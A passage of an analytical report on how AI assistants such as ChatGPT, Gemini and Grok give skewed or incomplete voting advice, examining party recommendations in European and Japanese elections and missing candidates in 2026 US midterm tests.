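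These gains are easier to achieve than they sound. People also vote on the economy, defence, the candidates and a party's record in office, so they weren't trying to pick the best match on three issues. An adviser who looks only at those issues has a good chance of finding a closer match. Atkinson and Saproza accept that a closer match on three issues doesn't mean the voter would have been better off overall. The comparison with the formula is a harder test, and Gemini chose a worse match than the formula did for 32% of voters.

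The three-issue limit matters most for parties whose distinctive positions are on other issues. For example, the data couldn't show that a voter chose the BSW because it opposes sending weapons to Ukraine. But Gemini and the formula received the same answers, so the missing issues alone can't explain why the two disagree. Gemini may have inferred voters' missing views from the ones it was given. If people who want strict immigration rules mostly appear in its training text as AfD supporters, it could have treated a voter with this one view as sharing the party's others.

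Gemini also received the voters in tables of 20, to save time. Its advice to one voter could therefore have depended on the other 19, for example if it applied the same rough rule to the whole table. In a full rerun, Gemini recommended the same party to 85% of voters, and the overall shares hardly changed. The skew towards the AfD was therefore not due to chance, but Gemini might still give different advice to someone who asks alone. Most people also describe their views in words rather than rating them from 1 to 11.

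### Denmark's old party and Spain's governing one

Language models tested just before Denmark's 2026 general election disproportionately recommended the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families in February and March, using fictitious voters based on real candidates' answers to a voting advice application. Some models never ranked Venstre, the Conservative People's Party or the Denmark Democrats first, though Venstre is one of the country's oldest and largest parties.

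Venstre dates from 1870, has supplied several prime ministers and was in government at the time. At the previous election, in 2022, it won more votes than any of the three favoured parties. Newness doesn't explain the pattern either, because the Moderates and the Denmark Democrats both entered parliament for the first time in 2022, and the models favoured one and neglected the other. The university gives no percentages, so it isn't clear how strong the skew was or how many models shared it. The models also answered without searching the web, and an assistant that does search might do better.

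The three favoured parties have clear positions, one on the left, one in the centre and one on the economic right. Venstre and the Conservatives are close to each other and to the Liberal Alliance on many issues. The Danish results might therefore be another case of the vacuum cleaner effect, with the Liberal Alliance drawing in voters from the rest of the mainstream right. This is a guess, since there are no figures here on which voters went to which party.

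In Spain, assistants most often recommended the governing Socialists (PSOE). In January 2026, Ferran Lalueza, Cristina Aced and Víctor Gil put 61 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, a total of 1,220 queries. According to the Open University of Catalonia's *Can AI decide how I vote?* (2026), the PSOE led in all four languages and on every platform. Sumar and Podemos, two smaller parties to its left, came next, far behind. Three of the five assistants declined to recommend a party in over 90% of cases, so most of the advice came from ChatGPT and Grok.

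Size can't explain the PSOE's lead over its main rival, the conservative People's Party (PP). The PP held 137 seats in the lower house to the PSOE's 121, Ebre Digital reported, and a poll by GESOP (2025) three months before the test put the PP at 29.0% and the PSOE at 27.8%. Prominence evidently doesn't guarantee a recommendation, though it may get a party mentioned. The PP appeared in 96.3% of answers, but its recommendation score was only 28.2, far below the PSOE's. The assistants also mentioned the far-right party Vox often but recommended it in fewer than 6% of cases, although it had 18.4% in the poll.

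Unlike the questions in the other studies, the Spanish questions named a concern without saying what the voter wanted done about it, as in "Which party should I vote for if my main concern is housing?" A supporter of rent controls and a supporter of tax cuts for builders would ask the same question, so no answer is right for both. The study therefore shows which party assistants choose when they know very little about the voter, but not whether the choice suits that person.

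Aced gives another explanation in *AI recommends you vote for Pedro Sánchez* (Sànchez Clivillé, 2026). The assistants consulted the PSOE's website more than the PP's, and she says this directly influenced the recommendations. She thinks assistants handle pages better when they contain questions and answers or tables. The influence might also run the other way, since an assistant that is already going to recommend the PSOE may be more likely to look up its policies. The assistants cited party websites less often than either Wikipedia (958 citations) or the newspaper *El País* (620).

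The comparison of languages is better evidence that what people write about a party affects the answers. Questions in Catalan produced more mentions of the Catalan parties ERC and Junts, questions in Basque more of EH Bildu and the PNV, and questions in Galician more of the BNG. These parties are far more prominent in their own languages than in Spanish. But a voter who asks in Catalan is also more likely to live in Catalonia, where ERC and Junts are on the ballot, so naming them more often is sensible.

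### What the favoured parties have in common

The table lists four traits that could explain why assistants favoured these parties. "Distinct" is a rough judgement of whether a party has a clear position of its own.

| Favoured party | Large? | Governing? | Much covered? | Ideologically distinct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVV (Netherlands) | Yes, led the polls | No, had left the coalition | Not measured | Yes, hard right |
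| GroenLinks-PvdA (Netherlands) | Yes | No | Not measured | Yes, main party of the left |
| AfD (Germany) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, far right |
| Red–Green Alliance (Denmark) | No | No | Not measured | Yes, far left |
| Moderates (Denmark) | No | Yes | Not measured | Yes, between the two blocs |
| Liberal Alliance (Denmark) | No | No | Not measured | Yes, free-market right |
| PSOE (Spain) | Yes | Yes | Not measured | No, mainstream centre-left |

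Only two of the seven favoured parties were in government, and assistants neglected Venstre, the VVD and BBB, which were also in government. Four of the seven were large, but assistants did not favour the CDU/CSU, which lost voters to the AfD, or the PP, although both were also large.

Media coverage is the trait most relevant to the claim about prominence, but none of the four studies appears to have measured it. The entry for the AfD comes from Damião and colleagues, who found that German news media gave the radical right more attention than its electoral weight would suggest. The PVV may well have received similar attention. A study comparing each party's media coverage with its share of assistants' recommendations would be better evidence than any of these four on whether assistants amplify prominent parties.

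A distinct position would explain six of the seven, but it is easy to find something distinct about a party after the fact. The explanation also fails for two parties in the Netherlands. The SGP wants government according to the Bible and DENK has a clear position on discrimination, yet Dutch chatbots recommended them for almost no voter profiles. In the Netherlands, at least, a party seems to have needed both a clear position and a well-known name to be recommended.

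That combination resembles what Kandpal and colleagues found about facts, where it mattered how often two names appeared together, not how often each appeared alone. The CDU/CSU is more famous than the AfD overall, but text about restricting immigration may mention the AfD more often. If so, the prominence that matters is how often a party is mentioned with an issue. This could also explain why models sometimes recommend a small party. *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (Stanford FSI, 2026) found that five models overwhelmingly recommended the Communist Party to left-leaning voters in Japan's February 2026 election, though it attributes this to which websites the models could read.

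### Ideology or ignorance

Language models have political leanings, which could also skew their advice. When Batzner and colleagues had six models respond to 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements, all six models' answers matched left-wing and Green parties most and the AfD least. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that 66 models' answers to a Swiss voting questionnaire were left of the parliament's centre. Brandl and colleagues' models were closest to Denmark's Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), six models were closest to Sweden's Social Democrats, but no difference between parties was statistically significant.

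A left-wing lean is consistent with the Spanish results but with few of the others. It would not lead Gemini to recommend the AfD too often or Dutch chatbots to favour the PVV, and the Danish models did not favour the two parties they most agreed with. One possible reason is that a model's lean affects its recommendation less when the prompt gives a detailed voter profile than when it asks about housing.

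A stronger rival explanation is that models don't know small parties' positions, which would produce some of the same results as popularity bias. Validaitor, a company that tests AI systems, asked models how particular parties had answered the Wahl-O-Mat, and the models were right 60% to 80% of the time. The best was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, so current models may well know more. Atkinson and Saproza also cite a 2025 version of *GermanPartiesQA* as showing that models struggle to place German parties. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated on small parties, though what we know about how models recall rare facts suggests that they would be.

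Such errors could lead a model to recommend a large party to voters who agree more with a small one. Suppose a voter agrees with the small party on 90% of statements and with the large one on 80%, and has the opposite view on the rest. The model correctly identifies 60% of the small party's positions and 95% of the large party's, and treats the others as neutral. Wahl-O-Mat scoring gives half a point for each neutral position. The model therefore calculates a match of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74% for the small party and 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 50 = 78.5% for the large one. It recommends the worse match even without a bias towards better-known names.

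A lack of training data could explain why assistants rarely recommend the SGP, DENK and perhaps Die Linke. It is a poor explanation for the CDA and Venstre, which people have written about for decades. But a model can misrepresent a party's positions even when its training data includes a lot about that party. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini may treat the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would push voters who want strict rules towards the AfD.

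Assistants may also lack information about parties in smaller countries, because their models are trained mostly on English text. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, found that ChatGPT and Gemini often failed to identify the right party when given profiles matching five Hungarian parties, including the newcomer Tisza.

Real users may also get different answers because an assistant may remember their earlier conversations. In a test with 160 American users before the 2026 midterms, ChatGPT's answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by a tenth of a standard deviation, when its memory was on, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). If the same happens in countries with many parties, an assistant might name the CDA to its supporters more often than the Dutch test suggests, but memory would not make this correction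 for voters without a party.

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing party names, as the experiments on product pages did with brand names. They could give Gemini the same German voters together with every party's positions, once under the real names and once as "Party A" to "Party G". If adding the positions raised Die Linke from 2% to about 5%, Gemini had lacked information about the party. If the AfD stayed near 29% under its own name but fell to about 20% as "Party D", the name itself would be raising its share. If it stayed at 29% under both, Gemini would probably be using something like the directional rule, which favours hard-line parties however well known they are.

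## New parties and open websites: Hungary and Japan in 2026

A well-known party usually has a long record in text (recorded prominence), strong support among today's voters (current prominence) and many web pages that assistants can open (reachable prominence). Because these advantages tend to occur together, it is hard to tell which one matters. Two elections in 2026 offer better evidence because each included a party with only some of them. Hungary's Tisza party had a short record but more support than any rival. The Japanese Communist Party had a long record and an open website but far less support than the governing party.

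### ChatGPT and Gemini before the Hungarian election

Tisza, led by Péter Magyar, became the main challenger to Viktor Orbán's Fidesz after the European and local elections of 2024. By the parliamentary election of 12 April 2026, Fidesz had governed for 16 years. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026) records only three other parties with national lists: the far-right Mi Hazánk, the satirical MKKP and the Democratic Coalition (DK), a small centre-left party.

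Three weeks before the vote, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. It published preliminary results in April in *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026). The researchers wrote five lists of political views, each copying one party's positions in Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application. They wrote two prompts for each list, one asking whom a voter with those views should support and the other asking how closely, as a percentage, the views matched each party. They ran each prompt ten times with each assistant, for 200 answers in all.

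The table shows the April results when the researchers asked for voting advice, with ten answers in each row.

| Assistant and voter's views | Correct party presented as the best match | Tisza mentioned | Parties not running mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Tisza's views | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| ChatGPT, Fidesz's views | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Gemini, Tisza's views | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| Gemini, Fidesz's views | 100% | 50% | 90% |

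ChatGPT named DK instead of Tisza as the closest match in half of its answers, though DK had no significant chance of winning the 5% of votes needed to enter parliament. It also mentioned Momentum, an older opposition party that was not running.

Only Gemini told the voter outright whom to choose, and only when the voter held Fidesz's views. Otherwise, the assistants compared the parties at length and presented some as closer to the voter than others, sometimes after saying they couldn't give voting advice.

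The requests for percentages produced a similar pattern. ChatGPT gave scores for Fidesz and DK in 90% of its answers, Mi Hazánk in 70%, MKKP in 5% and Tisza in none. Gemini gave scores for Tisza in 90% of its answers, but it included Momentum every time and MKKP and Mi Hazánk less than half the time. The scores were also unstable. Given the same Fidesz profile twice, ChatGPT put the match with the Socialists, who were not running either, at 25–35% once and 60–70% the other time.

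Ten answers are too few for precise rates. Even if ChatGPT picked Tisza 26% of the time, it would miss the party ten times in a row in about one test out of twenty. But the gap between the two parties is probably real. Fidesz led by five answers to none with ChatGPT and by ten to one with Gemini. If both parties were equally easy to identify, a gap as large as ChatGPT's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

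Liberties' full report, published in July, covers all five parties. According to Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, the failures to identify the right party were especially clear with Tisza. GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice* reports that ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza in 90% of cases, compared with 100% in April's figures. Marton (2026), in *Ga ChatGPT valgvinnerens politikk*, puts ChatGPT's success at no more than one try in ten. If the April and July reports count the same ten answers, they differ by a single answer. GMX adds that 96% of the two assistants' answers mentioned parties that were not on the national ballot.

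### Why they missed Tisza

The leading explanation is that the assistants relied on outdated information about Hungarian politics. Rónay (2026), in *Orbán Viktor felé terelte a magyarokat a mesterséges intelligencia*, points out that models could learn from fifteen years of government communications, news and analysis about Fidesz, but from only a short record of Tisza. The assistants also discussed parties that were not running, which supports this explanation. An assistant that had looked up the ballot would have found Tisza at once and would have had little reason to discuss those parties.

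Fidesz might instead have done well because so much of the text favoured it. Hispán describes a heavily skewed media environment in which pro-government outlets amplified the party's messages. That could explain why the assistants recognised Fidesz's views, but not why ChatGPT directed Tisza's voters to DK, another opposition party. The assistants' weaker Hungarian does not explain that either, since it should have hurt both parties.

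The assistants also didn't consistently take the government's side. For *Before and after the Hungarian elections*, the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz asked four assistants questions containing the two parties' campaign messages. Grok repeated false or misleading parts of Fidesz's messages in five of eight answers and made one mistake about Tisza's. Copilot made no mistakes about Fidesz's messages and five about Tisza's.

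Tisza's short record seems to have hurt it in a different way with each assistant. ChatGPT rarely mentioned the party. Gemini mentioned it in 70% of its answers to Tisza's voters but seldom matched it to its own views, probably because Gemini had little information about its positions. Tisza had never governed, so it had not passed laws that showed its positions, as Fidesz had. Liberties took the parties' positions from a draft of a questionnaire that Voksmonitor had not yet released, so the assistants couldn't look up the answers there.

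ChatGPT almost never gave MKKP a score, even though the party was older than Tisza, so age can't be the only factor. To get a score, a party may need years of coverage that links it to policies, and most coverage of MKKP is probably about its jokes.

### What Tisza's victory says about the effect

Tisza won 53.2% of the vote and 71% of the seats, while Fidesz won 38.6% and 52 of the 199 seats, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026). The assistants' omissions therefore didn't keep Fidesz in office. But the result doesn't show how many votes Tisza lost because of them, since its lead of 14.6 percentage points already reflects any loss.

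Nobody knows how many Hungarians asked an assistant for advice. Suppose 3% did, about the share of American adults who wanted a chatbot's suggestions on how to vote, and half of them held views close to Tisza's. If the advice had led that entire half to vote for another party, it would have lowered Tisza's share by 1.5 points, from 54.7% to the actual 53.2%. Nobody could detect a difference that small from the result alone. The real loss was probably much smaller, since many people would have ignored advice that left out the leading opposition party.

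In a closer election, 1.5 points could matter. Hungary elects 106 of its 199 members of parliament in single-member constituencies, where the candidate with the most votes wins. Splitting opposition voters among several parties therefore helps Fidesz even if nobody switches to it. Arning (2026), in *2026 Hungarian Elections and AI*, warned before the election that people who followed the advice might waste their votes. DK did fail to enter parliament, and all the lists other than those of Tisza, Fidesz and Mi Hazánk together received 2.6% of the vote.

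Tisza also had other ways to reach voters. Lakmusz found that in the last week of the campaign, Fidesz politicians posted on social media two and a half times as often as Tisza politicians, but their posts received 3.5 million fewer reactions. A newcomer with that much public attention can win without help from assistants. Tisza's win is weak evidence about a newcomer trying to rise from 2% to 6%, which might be hurt more if an assistant leaves it out.

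### Japan's governing party as the default

Japan's prime minister called an early election for 8 February 2026, and the parties released their manifestos only days before the vote. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested five models in the final week of the campaign: GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. All five could search the web, and one version of Grok could also search the social network X.

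The researchers submitted 36,300 profiles of fictitious voters. Each profile included the voter's gender, region and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. Most also included a left-leaning or right-leaning view on one of twelve issues, which the voter called the most important. In the prompt, the researchers listed the eleven parties competing for the seats that Japan allocates by party vote and asked the model to choose one.

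When the voter expressed no view, three of the five models often chose the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). GPT-4o Mini chose it in 48% of answers, Grok with web search alone in 50%, and Grok with both web search and X in 41%. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini recommended it less than 5% of the time, but they declined to choose a party in 55% and 66% of cases, respectively.

The refusals only partly explain those two low figures, although Miyazaki and Hall attribute the figures to them. Among the answers that named a party, the LDP's share was only about 10% with GPT-5 Mini and 14% with Gemini. So a preference for the governing party was common but not universal. The order of the list may have contributed to this preference, since the LDP always came first and experiments with product pages have shown that position affects a model's choice.

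All five models recommended Sanseito, a far-right party, and Team Mirai, founded in 2025, less often than their election results would suggest. The prompt named both parties, so failure to recall the names can't explain this. However, as in the Spanish test, these answers show only a model's default choice, not whether its advice suits the voter.

The consumption tax question is a better test of how models treat a new party. Before the election, the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun asked all the parties about the tax, and only Team Mirai wanted to keep the current rate. The LDP favoured a limited cut. Yet when a voter wanted to keep the current rate, GPT-5 Mini recommended the LDP about 68% of the time, GPT-4o Mini 43%, Gemini 37%, and the two versions of Grok 22% and 13%. The LDP was in power when Japan raised the tax to 10% in 2019, so the models may have relied on its earlier position.

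Refusals may also have reduced the number of recommendations Sanseito received. GPT-5 Mini declined to choose a party for 38% of voters who opposed admitting more foreign workers, compared with 16% of voters with left-leaning views. Sanseito was one of four parties that clearly wanted fewer foreign workers.

### Left-leaning voters and the Communist Party

On most issues, all five models recommended the Communist Party to voters who stated a left-leaning view, although other parties held the same position. The table shows how many parties took that position in Yomiuri's survey, and how much more often the models recommended the Communist Party to these voters than to voters who stated no view. For foreign workers, it counts the three parties that leaned towards accepting more, since none took a stronger position.

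| Voter's view | Parties that agreed, including the Communists | Rise in Communist recommendations, lowest to highest model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | 7 | 34 to 100 |
| Leave the constitution unchanged | 3 | 37 to 98 |
| Phase out nuclear power | 4 | 28 to 91 |
| Keep the number of seats in parliament | 3 | 17 to 82 |
| Allow separate surnames in marriage | 6 | 9 to 48 |
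| Cut the consumption tax | 6 | -7 to 6 |
| Accept more foreign workers | 3 | -7 to 6 |

Seven parties wanted to ban corporate donations. A model that chose among them at random would recommend each to 14% of the voters who held this view, but Grok with access to X recommended the Communists to almost all of these voters. One of the other six was the Centrist Reform Coalition, a much larger party formed by a merger shortly before the election. Its new name doesn't explain why Grok rarely recommended it, because Miyazaki and Hall also counted answers that named either of the merged parties.

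Some of the advice was wrong even when judged only by how well a party's policies matched the voter's views. When a voter wanted closer ties with China, GPT-5 Mini recommended the Communists 60 percentage points more often than when the voter had no view, and Gemini did so 42 points more often. The Communists had taken no side on this question, while the Social Democrats and the centre-right Innovation party clearly wanted closer ties.

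Right-leaning views could have a similar effect in favour of the LDP. Five parties fully agreed with amending the constitution, but GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok recommended the LDP to at least 97% of voters who wanted to amend it. This resembles the Dutch results, where chatbots directed most voters on each side of politics to a single party. This pattern can help a small party when models connect that party with an issue, but otherwise it can help the governing party.

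### Does the open website explain it?

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the Communist Party's advantage to which sources the models could access. The party's website, which includes its newspaper, Akahata, is fully open, while major Japanese newspapers have put up technical barriers against AI crawlers. A model searching for election news may therefore find the party's articles more easily than independent reporting, and may then treat those articles as journalism.

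The citations partly support this explanation. Party websites, mainly the Communists', were the most common type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, compared with 13% for national newspapers. But newspapers were the most common type in 48% of Grok's answers when it searched only the web, so the barriers evidently did not keep Grok from citing them. Grok still recommended the Communists to nearly every voter who wanted to leave the constitution unchanged or ban corporate donations.

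Evidence that models mistake party pages for journalism is also indirect. The researchers had models label 30 web addresses as news media or public relations. The models recognised newspapers and broadcasters reliably but sometimes labelled party pages as news. Akahata is a borderline case, since it calls itself a newspaper and looks like one. The test doesn't show whether a model gives different advice when it labels a page correctly.

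Turning off web search is the most direct test of the explanation. In March, Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment on four of the models with search on and off. Left-leaning views increased recommendations of the Communist Party in every case. Without search, the effect was as strong or slightly stronger for GPT-4o Mini and Grok, but much weaker for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini.

They also tested newer models, with 100 profiles for each. The table shows how much more often these models recommended the Communists when the voter had a left-leaning view, averaged over all twelve issues.

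| Model | Web search on | Web search off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 points | 60 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 points | 40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 points | 42 points |

Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern with search, but without it the model declined to choose a party in 96 of 100 answers.

So live access to the party's website can't be the main cause for most of these models. It may well matter for GPT-5 Mini, which relied heavily on party websites and showed a much weaker effect without search. The other models had already learned to link left-wing views with the Communist Party in training. The party has existed since 1922 and has opposed changes to the pacifist constitution for decades, so it probably appears in the training text in connection with that cause far more often than newer parties do.

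An open website could still have contributed through training, because developers' crawlers also collect open pages. If so, pages that assistants can reach today add to a party's prominence in the training data of later models. Researchers could measure the effect on live search by removing the party's website from the search results and repeating the questions. To measure the effect on training, they would need a model trained without the site.

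Access to current discussion on social media made little difference to Grok's recommendations. When Grok could search X as well as the web, the LDP's share of recommendations fell by 1.4 percentage points and the Communists' by 1.0, while the left-wing party Reiwa gained 1.9 points and Team Mirai 0.7. This small shift towards smaller parties suggests that newer sources can slightly reduce the influence of old associations.

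### Which newcomers lose and which small parties gain

The table compares six of the parties by the three kinds of prominence. Neither study measured how much text there is about each party, so the entries for "record" are rough judgements.

| Party | Long record? | Strong support in 2026? | Open to assistants' searches? | How assistants treated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidesz | Yes | Yes | Not measured | Recognised by Gemini every time and by ChatGPT half the time |
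| Tisza | No | Yes, won the election | Not measured | Rarely matched to its own views |
| DK | Yes | No | Not measured | Received many of Tisza's voters from ChatGPT |
| LDP | Yes | Yes | Not measured | Default choice of three of five models |
| Japanese Communist Party | Yes | No | Yes | Favoured for most left-leaning views |
| Team Mirai | No | More than its share of recommendations suggests | Not measured | Passed over in favour of the LDP, even on its distinctive tax policy |

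The four parties with long records did well whether or not they had much support, and the two newcomers did badly. Recorded prominence fits these cases better than current prominence. The evidence for reachable prominence is weaker because it depends mainly on results from two of the Japanese models.

New parties are most at risk when they rise after most of the training text was written and compete for voters whose views the models already link to an older party. Tisza fits this description, as does Germany's BSW, which Gemini hardly ever recommended. Being new does not always count against a party, as the Danish models' preference for the Moderates shows.

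A small party gains most when models treat it as the natural choice on an issue where several parties agree. Years of text linking it to that issue probably help more than a well-designed website, although open pages may add to that record. A new party can open its website on its first day, but Team Mirai's experience suggests that a unique policy is not enough if models still associate that policy with an older party.

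## Which candidates assistants leave out

In a race for governor or school board, an assistant's answer may be the first list of candidates a voter sees, whereas most voters in a national election already know the main parties. Tests before the 2026 US midterms found that assistants' lists of candidates are often incomplete. But no published study seems to have tested whether assistants leave out challengers more often than incumbents.

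### Accurate lists with names missing

In January and February 2026, States United, a nonprofit that works on elections, asked ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries common voter questions about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. It found no factual errors in 402 responses. But when it asked who was running for governor, 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers left out at least one declared candidate.

| Office | Incomplete lists, ChatGPT | Incomplete lists, Google AI |
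|---|---|---|
| Governor | 88.9% | 44.4% |
| Attorney general | 35.7% | 42.9% |
| Secretary of state | 28.6% | 42.9% |

These percentages come from very few answers. States United gives no counts, but its figures for each assistant and each state are consistent with 16 of ChatGPT's 18 lists of candidates for governor being incomplete, and 4 of Google's 9. The Google column covers only written summaries. Around 2 February, Google began answering many election questions with only links, which the researchers could not check for missing names.

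Researchers can find no errors in an answer that leaves out most of the candidates, because they check accuracy by comparing each claim in the answer with official sources. "Smith is running for governor" is true however many other people are running. Suppose nine candidates have declared and an assistant names four of them. All four names are correct (a precision of 100%), but five candidates are missing (a recall of 44%). The zero error rate measures precision, and a voter who wants to know the options also needs high recall.

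Candidate lists seem to be harder for assistants than voting rules. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models with web search on, using questions about voting procedures in ten states. In English, 16% of answers were incomplete or unclear and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 gave an accurate and complete answer 89% of the time. The two studies defined completeness differently and ran months apart, so the comparison is rough. The difference makes sense, though, because a state's rule on postal voting is usually on one official page and rarely changes, while people enter and leave a race for months.

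### How much of the field is missing

States United marked each list only as complete or incomplete, so an answer that missed one of nine candidates counted the same as one that missed seven. Even a good assistant will usually fail this test when the ballot is long. The table shows how often a list would be complete if the assistant named each candidate with the same probability, independently of the others.

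| Candidates in the race | Each named 90% of the time | Each named 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 9 | 39% | 91% |
| 61 | 0.2% | 54% |

Assistants probably don't omit names independently. They may leave out the same obscure candidate every time, which would make every list incomplete even if all the other candidates always appeared. ChatGPT's 88.9% could result from independent omissions or from repeatedly omitting the same candidate, but repeated omission is much worse for that candidate.

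States United says that most of the incomplete lists were for Arizona, where at least nine people had declared for governor and others could still file. This is true for the two lower offices, where Arizona seems to account for 13 of the 15 incomplete lists, but for governor it accounts for only 9 of 20. If ChatGPT answered equally often in each state, 10 of its 12 lists for Michigan and Pennsylvania were also incomplete.

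The assistants would probably have looked better if they had been tested in October. Some of the missing candidates may have declared only days before the test, and some may never have qualified for the ballot.

### Are the missing candidates from third parties?

The claim that assistants name the Republican and the Democrat but leave out third-party candidates comes from an interview with Thania Sanchez, who heads research at States United, in CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*. The study itself doesn't list the missing candidates.

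Sanchez's description doesn't fit the published test very well, though she may well have seen this in the answers. States United collected its lists before the primaries, when several Republicans or Democrats could be competing for the same nomination, so the missing names could include little-known candidates from either party. Models recall facts about obscure subjects less reliably, so third-party and independent candidates are probably more likely to be left out, but we have no count of how often this happens.

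We also don't know at what stage the names were dropped. Wikipedia was the main source for candidate questions. ChatGPT's answers about candidates for governor linked to it an average of 5.6 times, and those about the other two offices more than six times. Almost no answer about candidates linked directly to a state election site. Wikipedia's pages on big state races usually list minor candidates as well as major ones, so ChatGPT may have read about some of the people it left out. Researchers could check whether the cited pages contain the missing names. If the pages do, the model dropped those names while writing the answer, and a better search would not fix the omission.

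### Wrong races and wrong names

For smaller races, the assistant also has to work out which ones a voter can vote in. In October 2026, The Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to every race and candidate at addresses in every US county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 of these guides. In 48% of cases, the chatbots failed to give the congressional district for an address. Without the district, an assistant can name the right candidates for the House of Representatives only by chance.

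Some errors gave candidates attention they weren't due. ChatGPT added a US Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as running for federal office. The chatbots often relied on websites that contained mistakes and appeared to be AI-written. The Wyoming error put local politicians on a list where better-known names belonged, so these errors don't simply favor prominent candidates.

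Schaul and Duncan found frequent errors where States United had found none, probably because their task was much harder. A guide to every race at one address requires dozens of local facts, whereas States United asked about three statewide offices. States United also reported that error rates fell to zero from 6.9% for Google AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT in autumn 2025, but this doesn't show whether candidate lists became more accurate, because its first round asked only how to register and when the elections were.

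British tests also found many errors. CARE's *AI giving misleading advice on voting* (2026) reports that the BBC found inaccurate and confusing answers from several leading chatbots before the election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, on 7 May 2026. Wales had redrawn its constituencies and changed its voting system for this election, so answers based on older text were likely to be wrong. The blog post *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* reports that in a test with 75 questions about Scotland's election, held the same day, an average of 44.4% of responses were at least partly wrong. The rate was 46.2% for ChatGPT and 9% for Grok. Neither source gives the number of errors that involved a missing candidate.

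### When voters supply the ballot

Several of the voters interviewed in July 2026 for the Philadelphia Inquirer article avoided the problem of missing names by uploading a ballot. Robert Siebelink uploaded one listing California's 61 candidates for governor. Rikki Powers, a Democrat in Baltimore, photographed his ballot for the Maryland primary and asked Claude for bullet points on each candidate. The assistant then doesn't have to recall who is running, but it still has to find out what each candidate stands for, and it will find far more about some than about others.

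Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia, expects candidates who are vocal in the local press and on social media to benefit from AI assistants. This is his judgement about how the tools work rather than a measured result. If he is right, a talkative challenger could do better than an incumbent who avoids reporters. Campaign strategists are already acting on the idea by publishing more material in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points.

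Assistants may find little information about candidates for local office. *The 2026 Midterms*, by Finn, Bell and colleagues, reports that AI answers about elections tend to skew towards the national level. A candidate for Congress who appears in national news would then have an advantage over one known only in the district. Assistants might leave out every candidate for a town council.

The wording of a request can also favour people who have held office. Chris Johnson, a Republican in Atlanta with libertarian views, asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's primary was the most libertarian. It declined to answer until he told it to use the candidates' voting history, and then suggested Brad Raffensperger, the secretary of state, who was running for governor and later lost. Only people who have sat in a legislature have a voting history, so the request put newcomers at a disadvantage regardless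 of their views.

Before a school board election, David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, gave his assistant an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asked who best matched his values. This gave the assistant more equal information about the candidates, because everyone at the forum had a chance to speak, regardless of what the local papers had written about them.

### Incumbents against challengers

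Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project has the data closest to a direct test of whether assistants help incumbents. It audited ChatGPT in 160 users' accounts, covering five Senate races, and recorded which candidate each answer named first. The preliminary results cover partisan slant but not incumbency, and five races would be too few to separate the effect of holding office from that of party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so if it helps incumbents, it probably does so through which candidates it mentions, in what order and at what length.

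The LLM Election Observatory at MIT asks several chatbots the same questions every few days while varying the user's location, party and identity (Abazorius, *Q&A*, 2026). The questions cover topics such as election certification, news coverage and predicted results. The team said it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy, according to Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

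*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), the largest study of that election, put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models between July and November 2024. It examined what the models' answers implied about the candidates' personal attributes and about who would win. It can't show whether models treat established politicians differently from unknown ones either, because the main contest was between a sitting vice president and a former president, both world-famous.

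The campaign group Ekō found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok recommended candidates in Brazil in 2026 although the electoral court had forbidden it, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil*. That summary doesn't mention incumbency. AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* reports that when AFP asked ChatGPT for the best candidates in the 2026 elections, it picked Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema, who had each been elected governor of a large state. It left out the sitting president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. One answer can't establish a pattern, but it shows why a test should distinguish the current holder of the contested office from other well-known politicians.

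### A test based on the ballot

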